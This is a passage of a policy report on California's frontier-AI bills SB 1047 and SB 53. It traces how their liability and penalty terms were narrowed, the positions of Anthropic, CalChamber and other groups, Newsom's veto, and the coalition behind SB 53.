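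Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-founder of the data company Databricks, argued on 2 July that the bill would regulate "hypothetical risks" using tests that did not yet exist. He wanted the state to pay for research into how models behave and for public benchmarks, which developers would then use under pressure from customers and competitors. Legislators could require specific tests once researchers understood the risks, he said, noting that nobody had regulated cars in 1900.

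Assemblymember Damon Connolly asked whether this meant waiting for a catastrophe. Wiener answered that huge numbers of people had died before serious car regulation arrived in the 1960s. The comparison supports acting early, but it gives little help with Stoica's other point, about deciding what to require. Car regulators had decades of crashes to study, while in mid-2024 nobody had yet trained a model large enough for SB 1047 to cover.

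The objection is stronger against testing duties than against liability for harm. If the disasters are imaginary, liability for them costs a developer almost nothing, but the developer still has to pay for the tests, the audits and the lawyers. Someone who shared Stoica's doubts could therefore accept liability for actual disasters and reject SB 1047 because its penalties were tied to untested safety procedures.

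Researchers in AI ethics had been making a different complaint for some time. In 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that hypothetical dangers drew attention away from exploited workers, stolen data and the concentration of power. On this view, SB 1047 had the wrong priorities, because liability tied to mass casualties or $500 million of damage would have done nothing for a person who lost a job because of biased software. But the four also wanted AI developers to be accountable for what their systems produce.

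In its June letter, CalChamber argued, much as the ethics researchers had, that the state should regulate high-risk applications of AI rather than the technology itself. But CalChamber wanted to shift responsibility to people who misuse AI systems, not increase it for the companies that build them, as the ethics researchers did. On 2 July, only industry witnesses and Stoica argued against SB 1047 in any detail, and no ethics researcher or civil-rights advocate joined them.

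The bill's supporters gave two answers to people worried about present harms. Wiener acknowledged that SB 1047 would not address all of AI's risks and pointed to other bills on algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes. Gandhi argued that social media had shown the need to ask about harm before a technology spreads, which nobody had made Facebook do. His comparison appealed to advocates who had spent years fighting social media companies, but it left open whether the Legislature had time for both kinds of bill. AB 2930 was much narrower by the end of the summer, although nothing in the letters or testimony suggests that SB 1047 was the cause.

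### Liability for other people's misuse

CalChamber's most direct objection to the liability terms was that the person who means to do harm should be liable, not a developer "who could not foresee, let alone block" every possible use. Its witness on 2 July, Laura Bennett, compared SB 1047 to a law that would require makers of powerful engines to certify that nobody could use an engine to build a dangerous car, and would hold them automatically liable if someone did, even if the engine had no defect.

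The comparison has some merit, because American product liability law generally protects the maker of a sound component when another company builds it into a dangerous product, and a language model can end up inside thousands of products. But Bennett was wrong to say "automatically". The June draft required developers to certify that they had met the bill's duties, including taking reasonable safeguards, not that nobody would ever misuse a model. Wiener told the committee that it was "not a strict liability law". He accepted the analogy and used it against her, arguing that the state already expects engine makers to design for safety and drivers to behave.

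CalChamber also warned of criminal liability, but the only basis for this was a requirement that developers certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Wiener replied that the rule applied to deliberate lies, as it does on a driver's license application, and called the claim that developers would go to prison for honest mistakes a "scare tactic".

Wiener's main answer was that existing law already exposed developers to much broader liability. If someone used a model to burn down a building, he said, the victims could sue both the arsonist and the developer, whatever the model's size. This addresses the claim that the bill would create liability where none existed, but not the worry that its duty to guard against misuse would make it harder for a developer to blame the arsonist.

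The objection was strongest for open-source models. In June, CalChamber complained that developers might have to build in a way to shut down copies they no longer controlled. The Assembly privacy committee amended the bill so that the shutdown duty covered only copies within the developer's control. This solved the shutdown problem but did not settle who is responsible when someone else alters a model and causes harm with it.

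Wiener told the Judiciary Committee that once someone had changed a model enough, it would count as new and its original developer would no longer be responsible. The June draft set the threshold at 3 × 10²⁵ computing operations of further training (fine-tuning), nearly a third of what it took to train the smallest model the bill covered. Below that threshold, the original developer kept its duties.

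The privacy committee's staff doubted that any developer could keep a model safe through that much alteration. They noted that, according to OpenAI, a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which they estimated at about 200,000 tokens (fragments of words). Leaked and possibly unreliable figures put GPT-4's original training data at 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as much. On those figures, someone other than the developer could start to change a model's behavior with a tiny fraction of the training that would make them responsible for it. The staff proposed letting a new state office adjust the threshold from 2027.

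A change in a model's behavior is not necessarily dangerous, and the bill asked only for reasonable safeguards. But most of the safeguards available for an open model have to be applied before release. Once a company has published its model, it cannot watch for attacks, block a user or withdraw the model, as it could if it sold access through its own servers. Taking reasonable care may therefore mean deciding whether to publish at all. Supporters of the bill could accept a company withholding a model that helps people build biological weapons, but critics feared that cautious lawyers would advise against releasing much safer models too.

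Stoica predicted that, if SB 1047 passed, everyone would be using open-source models from overseas within a year, most likely from China. He cited a ranking in which three of the six best open models were already Chinese. The ranking shows that Californian developers had serious competition, but also that Chinese companies had caught up without SB 1047 being in force. Wiener said a laboratory could not avoid the law by moving to another state, because the law would apply to any developer doing business in California. His answer did not address Stoica's other worry, that researchers might leave for countries with more money and fewer rules.

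Startups were divided. CalChamber argued that the bill would hurt small companies indirectly, because large developers would hold back the models that those companies build on. Chamber of Progress thought the bill favored the largest developers over new competitors. Yet about half the supporters on the April list were small companies and investors, and the founder of one of them, Momentum, spoke for the bill on 2 July. These supporters may not have been typical, since several worked on AI safety or invested in it, but their support makes it hard to say that startups as a group opposed the liability terms.

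Patterson asked Wiener why the attorney general needed new powers if victims could already sue. Wiener replied that existing law lets people sue after they are hurt, whereas SB 1047 would define a developer's responsibility in advance and require testing, so that fewer people would need to sue.

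## How SB 1047's liability terms were narrowed and the bill vetoed

In August 2024, two weeks before the final votes on SB 1047, Senator Wiener removed most of the state's power to fine developers that had broken the bill's rules but had not yet harmed anyone. The bill kept nearly all of its liability for harm. Governor Newsom still vetoed it, but the reasons he gave did not concern those fines or the liability for harm.

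### From the March text to the enrolled bill

The Assembly changed the bill in two rounds, and the first made it stricter. In June the privacy committee removed a "limited duty exemption", which let a developer avoid most duties by certifying in advance that its model had no dangerous capabilities. It also removed the protection for good-faith errors and added outside audits. The committee's staff analysis, *SB 1047* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024), records that Wiener had agreed to keep working on the enforcement provisions. He agreed to this five weeks before Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put its own demands in writing.

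The second round came on 15 August, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with amendments that mostly weakened it. LegiScan dates the resulting text to 19 August and a further version to 22 August. The table below shows the five main changes listed in THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments*, along with three others. The March wording comes from the California Legislature's print of 8 April. The final wording comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the enrolled bill that both houses passed and sent to Newsom.

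| Term | March 2024 text | Enrolled bill | Who had asked for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for the safety protocol | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of it | Anthropic |
| False certification | Perjury, a crime | No criminal penalty | Anthropic, CalChamber, a startup founder |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | No division, but an existing agency and a new board take over some of its work | Anthropic, CalChamber, a startup founder |
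| Fine-tuned models | No cost threshold | Count as new models only above $10 million and 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Anthropic, with wider complaints from open-source developers |
| Civil penalty before harm | Any violation, read literally | Only for an imminent risk or threat to public safety | Anthropic |
| Injunction before harm | Only for an imminent risk or threat to public safety | Any violation | None found |
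| Damages | To "persons aggrieved" | "Monetary damages", plus punitive damages | None found |
| Published, uniform prices for models and computing | Required | Removed | Anthropic |

Anthropic had requested most of the changes in these rows, and Wiener said the amendments took its concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). But others had complained about the same provisions. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) quotes Daniel Jeffries, who runs an AI startup, objecting in July to the perjury clause and to "a small unelected board" setting vague standards. Wiener also credited the open-source community. The changes that followed Anthropic's requests are decent evidence of its influence, but they don't show that Anthropic alone persuaded him.

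The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" meant that a developer had to prove it had acted carefully, rather than that its protocol justified confidence that the model wouldn't cause a disaster. Under the earlier standard, a developer could do everything a careful company would do and still fail if the available tests were too crude to justify much confidence.

Anthropic had proposed a fine-tuning threshold of $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater, which would have been $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion. Legislators adopted only the $10 million figure and combined it with the existing computing threshold, so more companies that heavily altered someone else's model would have become developers with their own duties than under Anthropic's proposal.

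The new threshold left a gap that probably nobody intended. The bill made the original developer responsible for "derivatives" of its model, but the enrolled text counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the bill gave nobody duties for a copy that someone had stripped of its safeguards for a few dollars, because that copy was neither a new model nor a derivative. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the August text, describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version, which suggests that the gap was a drafting error. A court might have worked around it, because the bill still required developers to assess what later modifications could make a model do.

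### What the attorney general could still do

Under section 22606 of the enrolled bill, the attorney general could seek a civil penalty from a developer only for a violation that "causes death or bodily harm to another human, harm to property" or theft, or that "constitutes an imminent risk or threat to public safety". A minor exception covered retaliation against whistleblowers. The section attached no such condition to injunctions. The March text had placed a condition on injunctions but none on penalties.

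The grid attack described earlier in this report shows the effect. A developer skips a test, attackers use its model to wreck transformers, and the losses reach $500 million. Suppose the developer's only costs were labor and $120 million of computing power, which puts the model above the enrolled bill's $100 million threshold for training costs.

If the attorney general had discovered the skipped test before any attack, the March text would have allowed a fine of up to $12 million. The enrolled bill would have allowed a fine only if the danger was imminent, a word it did not define. But a court could have ordered the developer to run the test, or to keep the model off the market until it had. That order is more useful than a fine to the people who depend on the grid, but it is a much weaker deterrent to skipping the test, because a developer that got caught would probably just have to run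 the test and perhaps pay the state's legal fees.

After the attack, the developer could still owe $12 million if its violation had caused the damage. A late incident report might have counted as a second violation under the March text and added $36 million, but under the enrolled bill it would add nothing unless the delay itself caused harm or created an imminent danger. The maximum total fine for these two violations would therefore fall from $48 million to $12 million.

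A breach could bring a fine even if the harm was below $500 million, provided it led to an injury or to $20 million of damaged equipment. The bill set separate penalties for cloud companies of $50,000 or $100,000 per violation, capped at $10 million for related violations. These penalties no longer depended on the cost of a model.

The attorney general could also recover "monetary damages", but the text no longer mentioned "persons aggrieved" or otherwise specified whose losses counted. It sent penalties to a state law-enforcement fund but did not do the same with damages, which suggests that the drafters expected victims to receive them. The unsigned summary also describes damages as a way to redress the harm. But the businesses that lost $280 million in trade in the grid case would have had a weaker case, because their best argument for recovering purely economic losses had been that they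 were "aggrieved".

Punitive damages depended on section 3294 of the Civil Code, which requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. A developer that released a model after a test showed it could wreck a power grid might meet that standard, but one that forgot to run a test normally would not.

Several changes went against developers. A new clause voided any contract term that shifted liability under the act to customers in exchange for access to a model, so a developer could not have used its terms of service to make the utility pay. The clause on using corporate structures to avoid liability now applied when a structure would frustrate the recovery of damages as well as penalties. The factors for judging reasonable care, previously meant for an office drafting jury instructions, moved into the statute, and courts would have weighed them without any one being decisive.

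That last change removed the one factor that had helped victims establish causation. The enrolled bill also dropped the plan for model jury instructions. It kept the savings clause intact, so injured people could still have sued for negligence and pointed to the new statutory duties.

Both sides overstated how much the attorney general's powers depended on harm. According to Goldman, Wiener assured investors in early July that the state could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and "if a catastrophe then occurs". That did not match the bill's text at the time. The August amendments brought the rule on fines closer to his description, but the state still did not have to wait for a catastrophe.

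### Liability after harm, as Anthropic proposed it

Anthropic (2024) set out its demands on 23 July in a letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee. It declined to support the bill as written but offered to do so if legislators made all of its changes. It mainly asked them to stop deciding in advance what companies should do and instead hold companies responsible "for causing actual catastrophes".

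Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and applying it to a first product launch had exposed many ambiguities, even though the chief executive had helped draft it over several months. Anthropic thought a state office with less experience might require the wrong precautions. It wanted developers to have to publish safety protocols but choose the contents themselves. Under this proposal, a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its protocol fell short of best practice and this materially contributed to the catastrophe, even if someone else had used the model to cause the harm.

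In answer to CalChamber's position that only the person who misuses a model should be liable, Anthropic argued that developers have a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps to prevent them. Its reason was that a developer can train a model to refuse to take part in destruction. Anthropic contrasted this with a laptop manufacturer, which a court would not blame if a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer can't realistically prevent it.

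The company would have kept enforcement before harm on three grounds: failing to write, publish or follow a protocol; making materially false statements about one; and creating an imminent, catastrophic risk. Legislators limited fines more than the company proposed. Under the enrolled bill, a company that published no protocol could face an injunction, but no fine unless it had caused harm or an imminent threat.

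In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and its own proposal. It said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. The letter was not quite an endorsement, but it was a change from June, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called such regulation premature on a podcast.

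The August letter is better evidence of what Anthropic wanted, because by then the company had obtained many of its amendments and could list its remaining objections. It objected to injunctions before harm, the state's influence over audits, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, checks on cloud customers and the breadth of the whistleblower protections, but not to damages or punitive damages. It counted liability among the bill's main benefits, because tying a developer's liability to the quality of its protocol would give companies a reason to write good ones. So Anthropic preferred liability after harm to enforcement before it, at least at that point. It thought more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, and suggested insurance rules or private regulators as alternatives to stronger liability.

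The preference was convenient for Anthropic, which already had a safety policy, so a duty to publish one would have burdened it less than a competitor without one. Liability after a disaster is also uncertain because victims have to prove causation, while a fine for a missing document is easy to impose. Anthropic also described the protocols as a record of what companies themselves consider reasonable care, which could let an industry set its own standard. Courts have long resisted that. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for having no working radios, even though few other owners carried them, reasoning that a whole industry can be careless. The enrolled bill followed the same principle and treated comparison with other developers as relevant but not conclusive.

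A harder problem for deterrence is that a company can lose only what it has. If a developer is worth $20 billion, it stands to lose the same amount whether a disaster causes $20 billion or $2 trillion in damage. Anthropic argued that sceptics of catastrophic risk could choose not to guard against it, "though they do so at their own peril", but most of the harm would fall on other people. Anyone worried about the largest disasters therefore has a strong reason to want checks beforehand as well as damages afterwards, and the amended bill kept some of both.

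### Opponents the amendments did not win over

OpenAI wrote to Wiener on the same day that Anthropic wrote to Newsom. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle AI's national security risks and that the bill might drive engineers and companies out of California. Changing the liability terms could not have met the first objection. Anthropic agreed that federal rules might be better in theory but doubted that Congress would act in time. Two former OpenAI employees told Newsom that the company was resisting even "extremely light-touch requirements", according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*.

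Meta's objection concerned liability more directly. Meta releases models that anyone can download, and it had argued in June that doing so would put a developer at legal risk over safeguards it could not maintain once others had the model. The limits on shutdown duties and the fine-tuning threshold partly addressed this complaint. Developers would still have to take reasonable care before release, and they might still have to pay for harm that someone else did with a released model.

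In early August, before the Appropriations Committee's amendments, CalChamber again objected that the bill would hold developers liable for other people's misuse, even when someone had broken through a developer's safeguards. The duty to take reasonable care weakens this objection, because a careful developer could defend itself by showing its safeguards were sound. CalChamber also publicised a commentary by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, who argued that no developer can predict every use of its model and that the penalties would make people reluctant to share their work.

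Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents San Jose in Congress, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that the bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, non-consensual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs. A civil-rights group or a union might have raised the same concerns, but Lofgren used them to argue that California should set SB 1047 aside for further study. She did not propose an alternative that would make developers liable for any of those harms.

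CalChamber quoted her complaint approvingly. Some technologists made the same argument in July. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, told Goldman that he would love to see rules against non-consensual deepfake pornography, and Jeffries wanted the state to deal with weapons, self-driving cars and voice-cloning scams. The claim that SB 1047 neglected present harms came mainly from people who opposed regulating models, while groups working on those harms had either supported the bill or taken no position.

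Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, told Goldman that the aim of holding developers accountable was in line with his company's positions, but that the bill overlooked researchers and public bodies who train models together.

The August cuts did not satisfy the critics in Congress. In a 19 August letter to Assembly speaker Robert Rivas, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had added flexibility and clarity but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". They had already written to Newsom on 15 August. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker and Wiener's representative in Congress, came out against the bill on 16 August.

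### How supporters took the cuts

The three sponsors kept supporting the bill and celebrated its passage. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, a press release from Wiener's office, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said that SB 1047 reflected "months of constructive engagement" with industry, academics and open-source developers. None of the sponsors quoted there mentioned the penalties removed from the bill. This is weak evidence of their private views, because they were unlikely to criticise the bill in a press release meant to persuade the governor to sign it.

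Economic Security California Action had lost the most, because the enrolled bill dropped the pricing rules that matched its main concern. Yet its director, Teri Olle, called the Assembly vote a "watershed moment for responsible tech" in *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024). The bill still included the public computing cluster, which could also have reduced small developers' dependence on large companies. Olle's support suggests that she valued a first law on large AI developers even without the pricing rules.

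The Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for disclosure of the data used to train AI, was much less happy. In *California SB 1047*, its founders Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024) argued that lobbying had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". They objected most to the attorney general having to wait until a model had caused harm, which they compared to holding an oil company accountable for negligent drilling only after a spill.

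The charge that the amendments had severely weakened the bill is fair when applied to fines, because a developer could now break most of the act's rules before a disaster without risking a penalty. But the founders were wrong that the state could sue only after harm, and Brookings later made much the same mistake. Anthropic, which wanted weaker enforcement, was more accurate when it complained that injunctions remained available for the entire bill. In the oil example, the state could not have fined the company for a faulty safety valve, but it could have asked a court to stop the drilling.

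The coalition also worried that a weak law would let legislators believe they "took care of all that" and ignore AI in later sessions. This is one of the few explicit claims that SB 1047 might crowd out other protections. At the time, the coalition was working for AB 2013, a bill on training data, which the coalition linked to misinformation and privacy violations. Even so, it hoped that SB 1047 would provide a foundation for later laws if it passed. SB 1047 did not crowd out AB 2013 that year, since Newsom signed AB 2013 the day before he vetoed SB 1047.

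### Newsom's reasons

Newsom objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

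The second criticism resembles a present-harms argument. Advocates against algorithmic discrimination want rules for software used to decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care, whatever the size of the model behind it, and Newsom's criteria would suit such a law. But his first criticism, about small models, is an argument about catastrophe, and it implies that SB 1047 covered too few developers. He did not cite harm to workers or tenants as a reason to reject the bill, although he pointed to other bills he had signed on known risks such as deepfakes. The broadest bill on automated decisions, AB 2930, had failed in the Legislature before reaching him.

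Newsom's wording also resembles Lofgren's. His veto message refers to guarding against "demonstrable risks to public safety", a phrase that also appears in CalChamber's account of her August letter. This may be coincidence, since Newsom used it to describe the work of the federal AI Safety Institute. But he had received letters from House Democrats by then, and Congress is a more likely source for the argument than the civil-rights groups that had stayed out of the debate.

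The veto message never mentions liability, damages or the attorney general's powers. Its nearest reference is Newsom's agreement that there should be "severe consequences for bad actors", which could mean criminals who misuse a model, careless developers or both. His preference for regulating uses would still have affected who pays. A law about models puts duties on the company that trains them, while a law about uses mostly puts them on the hospital, bank or employer that runs the system. CalChamber had wanted responsibility to shift from developers toward these organizations.

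Liability may also have influenced Newsom, although his veto message did not mention it. At a technology conference twelve days before the veto, he expressed concern about the bill's chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers. A large part of the effect critics described was developers' fear of having to pay for other people's misuse. He also stressed in the message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Several of the best known had asked him to reject the bill, as had prominent members of his own party. None of this proves that he was protecting developers from lawsuits, since concern for the state's economy would explain the same remarks.

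In its August letter, Anthropic offered a more tactical explanation for the opposition. It thought the bill's supporters had made unnecessary enemies by underestimating the burden of peripheral provisions "until very late in the process".

Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill in his veto message both for going too far and for not going far enough. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he also rejected the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis, and said he would have welcomed the governor's criticism while there was still time to amend it. In July he had said publicly that he was seeking Newsom's feedback. The computing threshold had been in the text since February, and none of the August amendments replaced it with a test based on risky uses. Wiener had weakened enforcement to satisfy critics who told him what they wanted, but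 Newsom vetoed the bill over the threshold, which most of those critics had not asked Wiener to remove.

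## Why SB 53 left out liability for harm, and who then supported it

Senator Wiener introduced SB 53, his next bill on frontier models, in February 2025. That version mostly protected whistleblowers at AI companies, and its lack of reporting or auditing rules disappointed some AI safety advocates, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), a newsletter on state legislation. The Senate passed that version unanimously. In July, three weeks after Newsom's working group published its final report, Wiener expanded the bill to cover safety plans and incident reports. He wrote "No liability" at the end of one of his social media posts about the change.

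Senator Scott Wiener's office was more precise in September, when the bill was awaiting Newsom's decision. Its press release *What They Are Saying* states that SB 53 "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems". The word "new" matters because people injured by a careless developer could still sue for negligence, as before. The state could also collect civil penalties. Neither statement explains why Wiener left out liability for harm.

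### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 puts its strictest duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, these companies must publish a framework on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their models from theft and use outside evaluators. The bill doesn't set a standard for these precautions, so a company could describe weak ones, but it must follow whatever it publishes. For each new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, and it must regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

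Frontier developers with less revenue must publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. They also must not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation.

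The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and can reach $1 million. Committee staff mention no penalty for smaller frontier developers that break the reporting rules. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited an estimate that staff to handle these cases could cost the state at least a few hundred thousand dollars.

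The $500 million grid attack described earlier might not count as a catastrophe under SB 53. The bill covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. It covers a cyberattack only if the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", but in the grid case human attackers used the model to write their software. The July text also covered models that merely "assist in a cyberattack".

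The state could still seek a penalty for the skipped test if the developer had promised that test in its framework. The maximum would be $1 million, compared with $12 million under the final version of SB 1047. Under SB 53, the attorney general could not seek damages for the victims, who would have to rely on their own negligence claims.

SB 53 creates no new liability, but it might make those claims somewhat easier to win. A jury could compare what the developer did with what it had published. A developer that ignored its framework would also have broken a statute, so a victim could try to use the presumption of carelessness in California's Evidence Code. The developer would reply that legislators meant the framework to inform the public, not to set a standard of care. But the July text, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in full, includes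 a finding that safety depends partly on large developers "taking due care", a term from negligence law. The text also has a savings clause like the one in SB 1047.

### Why Wiener may have left liability out

One possible reason is that Wiener feared a second veto. He needed Newsom's signature, and his office made its statement about liability while the governor was deciding. But Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 had not mentioned liability for harm, which Wiener dropped, and had criticised the use of a computing threshold, which he kept. Wiener may have learned more about the governor's views in private, but he didn't say so in either statement.

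A second possible reason is the working group's report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out eight principles, which favor published safety information, outside evaluation, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. None of them proposes or rejects a rule on liability for harm, and the report does not argue for or against any particular bill.

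Bommasani and colleagues treat lawsuits mostly as a result of governments acting too late. One of their examples is the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student released in 1988. It compromised 5 to 10 percent of the computers on the internet within a day. The government prosecuted the student, but the weaknesses he exploited remained. They conclude that litigation is "an inherently reactive and piecemeal process". The example is weak evidence about developers' liability, though, because the prosecution was a criminal case against the person who released the worm, and nobody tested whether suing the companies that sold insecure software would have made them fix it.

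The working group's tobacco example is more relevant, and it supports liability at least as well as it supports transparency. Cigarette companies hid their own research on the dangers of smoking for decades, and it came out only because people could sue them. The lawsuits led to a 1998 settlement that was expected to cost the companies between $200 billion and $240 billion over 25 years. The working group concludes that earlier disclosure could have avoided much of the illness and the litigation.

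The group also predicted that publishing verified safety information would help careful AI developers "reduce their exposure to lawsuits" and leave those with suspect practices most vulnerable. Both effects depend on people still being able to sue. The report therefore gave Wiener good reasons to write a transparency bill, but no clear reason to leave liability out of it. MultiState thought the principles in the group's draft closely resembled the final version of SB 1047, which included liability for harm.

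Wiener also didn't follow all of the report's advice. The group advised against thresholds based on a developer's size, because small companies can build influential and risky models, but SB 53 has a revenue threshold. The report is a better explanation for what Wiener put into the bill than for what he left out.

The evidence is better for the third possible reason, opposition from industry. In June 2024, nineteen groups opposed SB 1047 outright. In September 2025, only five opposed SB 53 outright, and four more, including the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), said they would drop their opposition if Wiener amended the bill. The Civil Justice Association of California, which had opposed SB 1047, was on neither 2025 list, as one would expect if liability had been its main concern. But SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's required safeguards, shutdown capability and ban on releasing unreasonably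 risky models, and any of these changes could have reduced the opposition.

Wiener announced the omission in July, along with the expanded bill, so businesses did not win it by bargaining over SB 53. At most, he was applying a lesson from the fight over SB 1047. He may also have thought he was giving up very little, since he had told legislators in 2024 that victims could already sue. He gave no public reason, but judging by his conduct, he most likely dropped the liability terms because business groups had fought them hard and he considered them less important than testing and disclosure.

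### The September cuts

On 5 September Wiener narrowed SB 53 again, this time "to address opposition concerns", according to the privacy committee's staff. He cut the maximum penalty by 90 percent. The table compares the new rule with the penalties the privacy committee proposed in July.

| Violation by a large developer | Maximum in July 2025 | Maximum in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no serious danger | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation | $1 million, depending on severity |
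| Knowing but with no serious danger, or unknowing but dangerous | $100,000 | $1 million, depending on severity |
| Knowing and dangerous, first time | $1 million | $1 million, depending on severity |
| Knowing and dangerous, repeated | $10 million | $1 million, depending on severity |

The maximum fine fell only for developers that knowingly endangered people more than once, and it rose for less serious violations. Under the July version, a company that published a report late by mistake would have risked a $10,000 fine, or none if it corrected a first mistake in time. By September the only stated limit was $1 million, although a court would presumably impose far less for a late report. CalChamber's complaint about a $1 million fine for a paperwork error was therefore partly about a side effect of amendments meant to satisfy businesses.

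Even the maximum penalty is small for the companies involved. A developer with just over $500 million in annual revenue would lose about 0.2 percent of it per violation, and the largest developers would lose a much smaller share. Publicity about a violation, or its use in a negligence case, could easily cost them more than the penalty.

The September amendments also removed independent audits. From 2030, large developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their safety protocols and whether those protocols were clear enough to judge. In July, privacy committee staff had argued for the audits by saying that a teacher wouldn't let students grade their own exams. Audits could also have helped injured people, because developers would have had to keep each report for five years and a victim's lawyer could have asked a court to order its release.

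Contractors lost their whistleblower protection at the same time. The July text had protected freelancers, contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risks. By September the bill covered only employees, which excluded the outside testers who try to make models misbehave before release. Wiener went further than CalChamber's coalition had asked in July. The coalition had objected to calling contractors "employees" but had suggested the term "covered person" to protect both groups.

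Other cuts reduced what the public could learn. Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks from models used internally. They had to report the theft of a model only if it led to death or injury, whereas the July version required them to report any theft. A false statement about safety no longer broke the rules if the developer had made it reasonably and in good faith. Each of these changes would also leave a victim with less evidence about what the developer knew.

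### Who supported SB 53

The list of supporters grew from 40 entries in July to 56 in September, while the bill got weaker. Some supporters may have signed on before the last amendments, so the longer list doesn't show that every supporter approved of the cuts.

The mix of supporters also differed from the one behind SB 1047 in April 2024. Small companies and investors made up about half of the earlier list, but only about eight of the 56 entries for SB 53 were businesses. Catastrophic-risk groups such as Redwood Research, the Future of Life Institute and the Existential Risk Observatory supported both bills. The number of labor organisations rose from one to three.

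The largest change was that groups working with children, parents and young people joined. Common Sense Media and the Children's Advocacy Institute were on the list by July, and Mothers Against Media Addiction, ParentsTogether Action and several youth groups had joined by September. The Center for Digital Democracy and the Public Interest Privacy Center joined in the same period.

| Organisation | SB 1047 in 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
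|---|---|---|---|
| Encode, Economic Security California Action | Sponsors | Sponsors | Sponsors |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Sponsor | Not listed | Not listed |
| Future of Life Institute | Support in April | Not listed | Support |
| Anthropic | No support as written, then cautiously favorable | Not listed | Support |
| Iron Workers' district council | Support in April | Support | Support |
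| SEIU California | Support from June | Support | Support |
| California Federation of Labor Unions | No position found | Not listed | Support |
| TechEquity | Support in July | Support | Support |
| Oakland Privacy | Support if amended | Support | Support |
| Common Sense Media | No position found | Support | Support |
| Transparency Coalition | Criticised the August cuts | Not listed | Support |
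| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Support if amended | Not listed | Not listed |
| Consumer Watchdog | Support in July | Not listed | Not listed |
| SAG-AFTRA | Support in September | Not listed | Not listed |

Some groups that had favored SB 1047 were missing from the coalition for SB 53, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of SB 1047's three sponsors. The fund's absence may have more to do with staff than with policy. Nathan Calvin, who had spoken for the fund in 2024, was now general counsel of Encode AI, a co-sponsor of SB 53.

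The list of supporters and opponents also omits the best-known civil-rights organisations: the NAACP, the ACLU, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The listed group whose work is closest to theirs is Rights4Girls, which campaigns against the exploitation of girls. The Consumer Attorneys of California is again absent.

### Did dropping liability bring in new supporters?

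Liability does not appear to have kept present-harms groups away. SEIU California and TechEquity supported SB 1047 while the bill still allowed the attorney general to seek damages for victims, and Oakland Privacy was already prepared to support it if it was amended. The three groups' support for SB 53 mostly continued relationships that Wiener and the sponsors had built with them in 2024. TechEquity had also said that it wanted individuals to be able to hold AI companies accountable, so removing liability seems unlikely to have attracted it.

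The state labor federation and Common Sense Media are better candidates, since neither had a known position on SB 1047. But neither is known to have objected to its liability terms. Unions had other reasons to like SB 53. It would set up a fourteen-member group, including three labor representatives, to plan a public computing cluster. The group would have to consider how running the cluster could prioritise existing public-sector workers. These terms were in the July text before the federation joined, so they can't fully explain why it joined when it did. The working group's report deliberately left out AI's effects on work, so it gave labor little reason to join.

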